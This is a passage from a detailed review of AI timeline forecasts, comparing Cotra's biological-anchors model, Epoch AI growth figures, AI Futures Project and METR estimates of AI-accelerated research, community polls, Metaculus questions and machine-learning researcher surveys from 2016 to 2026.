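In Epoch AI's figures, training computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient each year. The product, allowing for rounding, is 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute. Cotra and Davidson had expected this total, rather than training computation alone, to grow 3.6-fold a year. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the trend towards longer training runs and expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, when the measured rate was 200%.

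The median requirement in Section 2 was nearly 12 orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2020. The table shows how much each error mattered by dividing 12 orders of magnitude by the growth rate, assuming constant growth. The 2.8 for Cotra's expected growth in computation is her 3.6-fold total divided by her 1.3-fold rate for algorithms.

| Inputs | Computation × algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years needed | Date |
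|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8 × 1.3 | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Epoch AI's computation, Cotra's algorithms | 3.6 × 1.3 | 4.7-fold | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Cotra's computation, Epoch AI's algorithms | 2.8 × 3.0 | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's | 3.6 × 3.0 | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes nearly nine of the ten years. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model, which also includes the feedback loop, he got a forecast of AGI in 2030.

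Cotra deliberately assumed slower algorithmic progress than the 16-month halving time measured on image classifiers, but even the measured rate was much too slow. The measured rate implies a 1.7-fold gain a year, which would have moved the first date in the table only to about 2038. Alexander cites later research showing that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already made most of the easy gains on the old image test, while the most advanced AI systems still had a lot of room to improve.

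Marius Hobbhahn had criticised the model for entering such rates as single numbers, which hid uncertainty about the date. As the table shows, a forecaster who thought algorithms might improve by anything from 30% to 200% a year would have had to spread the date over about nine years for that reason alone. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis would have exposed the problem and led to more weight on early dates. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

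The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast, because Crox's comparison tested how fast effective compute grows but not how much of it a transformative model needs. Errors in that requirement matter less when growth is faster. At 3.6-fold a year, the lifetime anchor falls in 2029 and the evolution anchor in 2052, a gap of 23 years. At 10.7-fold a year, they fall in 2025 and 2037, so the choice of anchor, which took up most of Cotra's report and much of the argument over it, changes the date by about a decade.

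Alexander tries to narrow the requirement further using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In early 2026 the best models were approaching one day, and Alexander concludes that this rules out the short-horizon anchor, which is based on a horizon of seconds. The inference is doubtful because Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, and a model trained on short examples might still complete long tasks by doing them one step at a time. The short-horizon anchor remains untested because, on the corrected growth rate, the largest runs of 2026 would be worth about 10^29 operations with 2020 methods, a thousandth of what the anchor requires.

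### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

By 2025 the most widely discussed forecasts came from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which took a different approach. Its analysts tried to date the automation of AI research directly from trends in what AI systems could already do. They use three milestones, in increasing order of difficulty:

- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
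- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

In April 2025 the project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The team kept it set in 2027 partly because he still thought that was the single most likely year.

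Evidence from the following months gave little support to very early dates. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August, but they did not (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). The time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but had not made a very large jump.

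In December the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presented a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. Much of the change came because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the period before it could automate coding completely. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

The dates then moved back. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had switched to a newer version of METR's measurements and added results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's shifted by a similar amount.

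Time horizons were an awkward basis for these dates because nobody knew how long a horizon an AI would need to replace every programmer. In August the team added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a version of the uplift method with only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers work twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

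The forecast date depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. An earlier METR study found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, asked in April, put the speed-up at four times on average. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged, a starting speed-up of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and a speed-up of four gives September 2027.

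All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found encouraging. Their final judgements still differed widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates are for the Automated Coder and assume nobody slows AI development. Kokotajlo's median for it was two years earlier than in December, when the new model had moved the same kind of date several years later. He gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

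### METR's estimate and the forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week investigation by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

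METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or whether its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

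The cause of an acceleration matters more for timelines than its speed, because a company that grows faster by buying more chips must keep buying them, while AI that improves AI could keep accelerating. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

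Cotra, who had joined METR but didn't work on the assessment, explained why doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computation. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. (Epoch AI's growth rates, used above, would require slightly more than three.)
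2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase grows with time. Cotra's guess for late 2026 was about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI was multiplying their output by 12, which is close to Cotra's estimate. The agreement is some reassurance, but Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and people who use AI all day may overestimate how much it helps them.

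Her own views had changed a great deal during the year. In January, on Planned Obsolescence, she had given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. In a post there a month later, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. In November she called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year.

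Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They named METR's report as the largest single reason for the revision.

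From METR's figures they estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. METR's main measurement was 1.9, and counting 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about the same result. In the AI 2027 scenario, progress reaches that speed five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The December model had put coding automation later largely because the team expected AI to help less before that point, and METR's estimate contradicted that assumption.

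Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning the new estimate into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
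| Trend in how much each gain on the benchmark index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's internal data, and an error in either would move several dates together. The earliest date needs particular caution because the team got it by keeping only the runs of its model that matched an outcome to which the model had given a very low probability. Those runs may be right, but the model itself may also be wrong. The team looked for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion. When the team also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later.

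Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median arrival of superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, assuming no slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her 2020 report, now considered an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz gave the Superhuman AI Researcher slightly less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He thought many people were now making changes they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar acceleration.

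Karthik Tadepalli first published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with that position. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that those findings are evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually accept that AI may become very good at AI research. They doubt that an automated researcher could quickly produce an AI that beats experts in every other field, because the necessary data may be slow to collect. METR's report doesn't cover that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computation for experiments explains part of the acceleration, which would mean that AI explains less of it.

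The first objection is strong against the forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI but much weaker against the forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher, which concerns only AI research. The second objection weakens both forecasts, but it is hard to settle because of the redactions.

### Whether the 2020 forecast is wrong yet

A defender of the 2020 report could accept all this and still argue that its forecast has not failed. Cotra defined transformative AI by a tenfold rise in economic growth, and an AI that automates AI research, or even all office work, may not cause that large a rise. The report's median date is still 24 years away, and its model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030.

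This reply depends on a long gap between very capable AI and very fast growth. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk believe in such a gap. She suggests making the disagreement precise by imagining that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and industrial chemistry. Each person would then estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. Someone who answers "two" could reasonably expect AGI in 2028 and explosive growth decades later.

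The reply is correct about the definition. No date in the forecast has passed, and the model gave some probability even to an arrival in 2029. But the model forecast when someone could afford to train a system that would speed up growth if people used it wherever it was profitable. Slow adoption by businesses would come after that point, so it can't justify the 2050 date.

Such a system may need much more computation than the systems of 2026, but at the growth rate Epoch AI measured, developers would reach even the evolution anchor in about 2037. Cotra gave only a 10% chance that this much computation would not be enough. For the median to stay near 2050, growth in effective compute would have to slow in the next few years much more sharply than in Cotra's model. That could happen, since budgets can't keep multiplying indefinitely.

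## Polls of the AI safety community and open forecasting platforms

In 2020, many people in the AI safety community disagreed with Cotra's estimate of 2050, and some recorded their own dates in polls of LessWrong and effective altruism readers or on the forecasting site Metaculus. Most of the polls were small, and their respondents were self-selected.

### Fourteen probability curves from 2020

In August 2020, a few weeks before Cotra posted her draft, *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) asked LessWrong users to forecast when "human-level AGI" would arrive. Fourteen people used Elicit, a tool built by the research organisation Ought, to enter a probability for each range of years up to 2100 and for everything later. The organisers combined these forecasts, giving more weight to those with more votes from readers. Their summary, *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, puts the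 combined median at June 2047. The individual medians ran from June 2030 to after 2100.

The most likely date on the combined curve was November 2033, more than 13 years before the median. Ethan Perez's forecast helps explain this early peak. He thought developers might reach AGI with existing methods in three stages: human-level language (a 3/4 chance), then vision (2/3), then the ability to act in the world (1/2). Multiplying these gives 25%, which he placed between 2024 and 2037. Otherwise, AGI would need breakthroughs that he had no good way to date, so he spread 60% evenly over the century and left 15% for after 2100.

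The user datscilly relied partly on a rule of thumb that something has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. AI research began with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, 64 years before the forecast, so the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2084 and a 25% chance by about 2041. Another user suggested counting years of researchers' work instead of calendar years, which gives a much earlier date because researchers had done most of that work in the previous decade.

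Some of the spread in forecasts comes from the organisers' loose definition of AGI. One participant counted only a system that could make and carry out plans, and would not count separate AI services as AGI even if they did most of the world's useful work. Another, whose median was after 2100, later realised that this date reflected how long it would take people to specify what they want from an AI. The same participant expected AI to beat humans at any well-defined game much sooner.

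The thread's median was three years earlier than Cotra's, but its combined curve gave about a 30% chance of AGI by 2036, twice her personal estimate for TAI. Karnofsky's TAI forecast, which a reader later added to the thread for comparison, gave a 10% chance by 2036 and had a median of 2060. A funder planning for the next 15 years would care more about the differences in the 2036 probabilities than about the three years between the thread's median and Cotra's.

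### Kokotajlo's dates and the argument over language models

One participant described Kokotajlo as the most bullish of the other forecasters. His median was late 2034, and he gave a 39% chance of AGI before 2030, while a user named SDM gave 5%.

SDM and Kokotajlo disagreed about how far language models could go. SDM thought a much larger GPT-3 might soon understand language about as well as people do, but saw long-term planning and the discovery of new kinds of action as separate problems, each perhaps as hard as language. SDM therefore thought that solving them all within five years would take a sudden jump in progress. Kokotajlo replied that existing trends were enough, because they implied that a model a thousand times bigger than GPT-3 would appear in about three years and match people on almost all text-based tasks.

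Another user proposed a bet at odds halfway between the two probabilities. SDM would pay $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it did not. By their own probabilities, each could expect to gain about $17. SDM accepted, but Kokotajlo pointed out that if he won he would either be dead or have much less need for money. To him, the bet was a 61% chance of paying $22 and a 39% chance of getting nothing. For the same reason, a refusal to bet on early AGI is weak evidence of whether the forecaster expects it.

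A year later, Kokotajlo wrote in the same thread that his median had moved to 2030. He had also lowered his probability for the years up to 2025, because he had realized how hard it was to scale up computing. A 10,000-fold increase would require new chip factories as well as more money.

Other participants also gave new dates. One moved from 2079 to about 2060. Another settled on about 2045, then discovered that they had said about 2040 in 2019, before Cotra's report led them to expect AI later.

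### What people remember believing

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly those in Oxford, of having believed AGI was 30 or more years away and letting that view control funding. He asked for contrary evidence from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 because, he argued, people could predict early AGI after that without losing much status.

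In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take*, Kokotajlo remembered changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as support for his long-held suspicion that forecasters choose inputs to fit an intuition. Kokotajlo agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions, but he recalled that this model had changed his own intuition.

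His comments from 2020 and 2021 are consistent with this memory. His median was late 2034 before Cotra's report became public and 2030 about a year later, so adjusting her model may have moved it four or five years earlier. But his median was already 15 years earlier than hers when he drew the first curve, and the published spreadsheet can't explain that gap.

Defenders of Open Philanthropy recalled that many of its staff had median forecasts less than 30 years away, and that most of its AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios in which AI arrived earlier. Someone who helped build Davidson's model of AI speeding up AI research said the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Another person remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to the foundation. The speakers took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because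 they feared that saying so openly would persuade others that AI was worth building without persuading them that it was dangerous. If such caution was common, the public record from those years suggests later dates than the community actually expected.

In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked well-known staff there to draw probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. He published the medians of the eight curves in 2025, in a reply to *Contradict my take* on the Effective Altruism Forum: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Because the curves were drawn in 2017, they are better evidence of the forecasters' views at the time than later recollections. Someone else in the discussion remembered Ord's own median as 15 years away, or 2032, but the median of his curve was 2034.

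Ord's list is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, since six of the eight people on it expected AGI within 18 years. But it covers only one institute and isn't direct evidence about the people who controlled Open Philanthropy's money. The foundation already assumed at least a 10% chance of early TAI in its grantmaking, but Yudkowsky had rejected that kind of concession in advance because he thought treating early arrival as a 10% possibility was part of the mistake. Better records of what staff believed would not settle that disagreement.

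Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own that can be checked. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the bet as not totally serious. He disliked the practice of exchanging timelines, which he compared to trading astrological signs.

### Polls that asked for a single year

Later community polls asked people for a single year rather than a whole curve. Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, counted 558 responses to the 2023 general survey of LessWrong users. The median answer was 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity, loosely the point after which change becomes too fast to predict. More than 3,000 people took the LessWrong survey in 2016 but only 61 did in 2020, so differences in results between rounds could easily come from differences in who answered.

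In late 2025, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put similar questions to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. The median answer for when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do was 2035, and for the singularity it was between 2038 and 2039. About 15% expected AGI by 2030 or sooner. Voters had to choose from 21 fixed answers, with none between 2032 and 2035, and the poll's author estimated that a continuous scale would have given a median of about 2034 rather than 2035. One commenter thought the chance of AGI by 2035 was far below one in 10,000 and doubted that anyone could give a meaningful median.

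The five-year difference between the two polls does not show that anyone moved their forecast later. The author suspected that effective altruists who worked on AI were more likely to vote than other effective altruists. If so, the median would be later than 2035 for all effective altruists and earlier than 2035 for those working on AI safety.

A February 2026 survey went to attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risks, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as an AI system, or several together, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, the automation only had to be feasible, whether or not it was adopted.

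Their median was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Some of these dates were later because the definition included physical work, and one respondent would have subtracted one to three years for computer jobs alone. This definition is closer to the researchers' HLMI than most definitions of AGI are, though it allows for almost a tenth of roles that machines can't do.

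Forty-eight of the leaders also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI, and the median was 2030. The two medians imply roughly a 7% chance of AGI in each year until 2030, then about 13% a year until 2033. The typical leader apparently expected the annual chance to rise as AI improved.

The narrow range of answers shows how closely the leaders' medians agreed, not how confident each leader was. One person's forecast can span a far wider range. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence had its 10% point in 2027 and its 90% point in 2195.

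Critics complained that the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion within the safety community. One guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Other groups include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its allies, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic ML researchers. One attendee thought about half of the main groups had decent representation. The survey is good evidence about the leaders who came, but weaker for the field as a whole.

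### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines users' probabilities into a community forecast. As a group, its users are neither safety analysts nor a sample of ML researchers. One participant in the argument over Open Philanthropy thought the site drew disproportionately on people who worked in AI, and on rationalists and effective altruists worried about AI risk. Its users therefore overlap with the safety community to an unknown extent.

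Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. A user called Anthony opened the easier one in January 2020, about "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can do a set of tasks most college graduates would find easy. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the tasks include solving the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The system must also be able to explain how it works.

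The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 2050 in early 2020. By 2022 it was October 2042, and in 2023 it reached January 2026. This was a shift of 24 years in about three years, more than twice as far as Cotra moved her date for TAI between 2020 and 2022. The median then began to move later. In December 2024 it was December 2026, and by the second half of 2026 it was September 2027.

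The question was still open at the end of January 2026, so the 2023 median was too early for the event as Metaculus defined it. But that event includes someone testing a system and announcing the result, and an AI could have all the required abilities for some time before anyone put it through every test.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market, lists the criteria. A single system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. It must also show expert knowledge and programming skill, and be able to assemble a complicated model car. This last task requires robotics, which most other definitions of AGI leave out.

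| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The median moved more than three years later during 2025, then more than two and a half years earlier in 2026. Copies kept by Longterm Wiki show part of the second change, from April 2033 on 26 February to September 2032 on 15 March. The last row predates METR's November report on Anthropic, so that report can't have caused the change.

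In 2025 the forecasts of Metaculus and the AI Futures Project both moved later, and in 2026 both moved earlier. They may have been reacting to the same evidence, or Metaculus users may have been reading the AI Futures Project. In February 2026 the Metaculus median fell in the same year as the safety leaders' median. Because these groups overlap and read each other's work, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

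The Metaculus question also gained forecasters, from 1,437 in December 2024 to about 1,900 by the second half of 2026, so some of the movement in its forecast may come from new users.

Forecasts can be much less stable on questions with few forecasters. Around the time of the 2020 LessWrong thread, a commenter noted that the Metaculus median for an AI-style explosion in economic growth had jumped from 2093 to 2189 within a week. Related questions can also have inconsistent forecasts. In 2026, Metaculus users gave a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the harder AGI question. Medians don't add exactly when the distributions have long tails, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. It is still odd to expect superintelligence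 before the system described in the harder AGI question, which must be able to chat convincingly and build a model car.

### Who joins the safety community

Because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join the safety community, its opinions can differ sharply from those of researchers as a whole. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within ten years and the other 800 expect it later. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second go into AI safety, 20 of the 28 people who join, or about 71%, expect AGI within ten years. Only 20% of the original 1,000 expect it that soon, so the two groups differ even though nobody has changed their mind or learnt anything new.

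People who worry about AI but expect AGI much later may also work in a different field. A commenter on the leaders' survey pointed out that those concerned mainly with present harms often call themselves AI ethicists, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

Older research on selection effects mostly concerns people trying to build AGI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like those of non-experts. AI Impacts later used a corrected version of the collection to compare AGI researchers with other AI researchers, and found that the AGI researchers expected human-level AI substantially sooner. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least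 60 years between the least optimistic.

This could be because optimists choose to work on AGI or because specialists know something that other researchers don't. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also only indirect evidence about safety analysts, who have a similar reason to enter their field but do different work.

Who chooses to join a group can explain why its forecasts are early, but not why a member's forecast changes. Cotra, Kokotajlo and the LessWrong user who went from 2079 to about 2060 all changed their forecasts. They may have learnt from events or followed people around them. In an October 2022 survey reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023), 91 LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum users most often named themselves as the person whose judgement they relied on most. But people are poor judges of how much their friends influence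 them, and Cotra had acknowledged that pressure in her own case.

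## Surveys of machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2026

Surveys of researchers about human-level AI began decades before the ESPAI series. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts 19 surveys on the subject, the earliest published in 1972. The combined forecast was later than 2030 in every survey and between 2035 and 2050 in most. In surveys from 2016 on, it was typically between 2040 and 2070.

This is partly because the question became harder. In a 2012–2013 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The first ESPAI team made that definition stricter, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. As *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* points out, the easier standard should produce earlier dates even if opinions about AI are the same.

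### Stable dates from 2016 to 2022

The first round ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, shortly after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The team invited researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. The 352 people who replied, 21% of those contacted, gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years (2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (2061). A smaller group answered the FAOL question, giving it a 10% chance within 20 years (2036) and a 50% chance within 122 years (2138).

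These averages combine very different forecasts. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while the equivalent figure for those who studied in North America was 74 years. For China and the United States, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Citation counts and seniority made no detectable difference.

Technical knowledge probably doesn't explain a gap of almost half a century between these groups, since they publish at the same conferences and read the same papers. Much of each person's answer presumably reflects something else, perhaps general attitudes to technology. Grace and colleagues found that Asian-educated respondents gave significantly earlier dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

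Nearly four in five of the researchers invited in 2016 did not answer. The survey team looked up public information on about 400 of these non-respondents and found that they differed only slightly from the respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Those characteristics are therefore unlikely to have distorted the results much, but one that can't be looked up, such as enthusiasm for the subject, could have.

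A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh also gave some outside support to the 2016 dates. Walsh put an almost identical question to a broader range of specialists and got medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 2057 as the comparable figure for its own respondents, so specialism mattered far less than the region where people had studied.

A second survey, with some of the same organisers, followed in 2019. By then Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 had greatly improved what computers could do with text. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 524 of the 2,652 authors contacted from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences responded (20%), and that 296 of the responses were usable for the forecasts. People answered between 16 September and 13 October 2019, but a technical error had left questions out of some copies, so the organisers sent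 out a corrected version in March 2020.

The 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. This is two years later than the 2016 respondents' date of 2058, calculated using the same method of combining individual curves. The original 2016 figure was 2061 because the team had combined the curves differently.

The 2019 survey also defined the event more loosely, as AI performing almost all economically relevant tasks rather than every task. This easier definition should have produced an earlier date if opinion had not changed. Researchers may have become slightly more cautious, or they may have paid little attention to the definition. Respondents to the same survey forecast earlier dates than before for several near-term milestones, including an AI-written bestseller.

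In 2022 AI Impacts returned to the original wording with small changes. GPT-3 was then two years old, and image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 were new. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and that 738 (17%) replied between 12 June and 3 August. Respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029.

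The median HLMI date from the 2022 survey has been published as both 2059 and 2060. AI Impacts first reported a wait of 36.6 years, rounded it to 37 and added it to 2022 to get 2059. The later paper by Grace and colleagues also gives a wait of 37 years but puts the date at 2060. Rounding probably explains the difference, because people answered in mid-2022, and 37 years from then is mid-2059, which rounds up to 2060. The team may also have recalculated the curves slightly, since the same paper gives the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 rather than 2138. The one-year difference matters because the HLMI date has changed so little since 2016, by one year using the later figure and two using the earlier one.

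The median date barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and a rough calculation shows how little researchers' views changed. If the probability in the 2016 forecast rose evenly to 10% in 2025, then evenly to 50% in 2061, and continued at the same rate, nearly 7% of it fell before 2022. Someone who had learnt only that HLMI had not happened by then would have given a 10% chance by about 2030 and a 50% chance by about 2064. The 2022 survey's answers were 2029 and 2060. After six years that included the arrival of large language models, the median was therefore only about four years earlier than the passage of time alone would have produced.

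FAOL moved the other way, to 2164, 26 years later than in the first report of the 2016 survey. This is more likely to be noise than a response to AI research in those years, which could not plausibly have led respondents to expect the automation of every task slightly sooner but the automation of every job a generation later. Fewer people answer the FAOL question, and the curve is so flat more than a century out that a small change in the average probability moves the median by decades.

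### The shift of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost four months after the 2022 round closed, and followed it with a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The next round ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. The team invited authors from six venues, adding ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR to the original two.

| ESPAI round | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
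|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The table omits the 2019 survey because that survey used a different definition. The 2023 medians come from subsets of the 2,778 respondents (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL) because the team gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short.

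In fourteen months the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier. Both waits fell by about 35%, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL. Researchers seem to have decided that everything would take roughly two-thirds as long as they had thought. The two percentages match so closely partly by luck, because the FAOL figures are erratic.

Chance is a poor explanation for the shift itself. Grace and colleagues tested the shift among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and named a year for each. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one for HLMI would appear in about 1 in 10,000 surveys, and one as large as that for FAOL in about 1 in 200.

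A change in who answered is a more serious possibility, but it does not seem large enough to explain the shift either. The added venues made no notable difference. Because of the regional gap, the date could have moved without anyone changing their mind if more of the 2023 respondents had studied in Asia. But if the gap was still 44 years, as in 2016, their share would have had to rise by about 30 percentage points, with an equal fall in the share educated in North America, to move the date by 13 years.

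That leaves a real change of opinion, and the events of the year are the obvious cause. As background to the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues describe broad progress in AI over the preceding year, the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed letters about AI safety, and governments' first steps towards regulation. Comparing two anonymous samples can't show which of these events changed people's minds.

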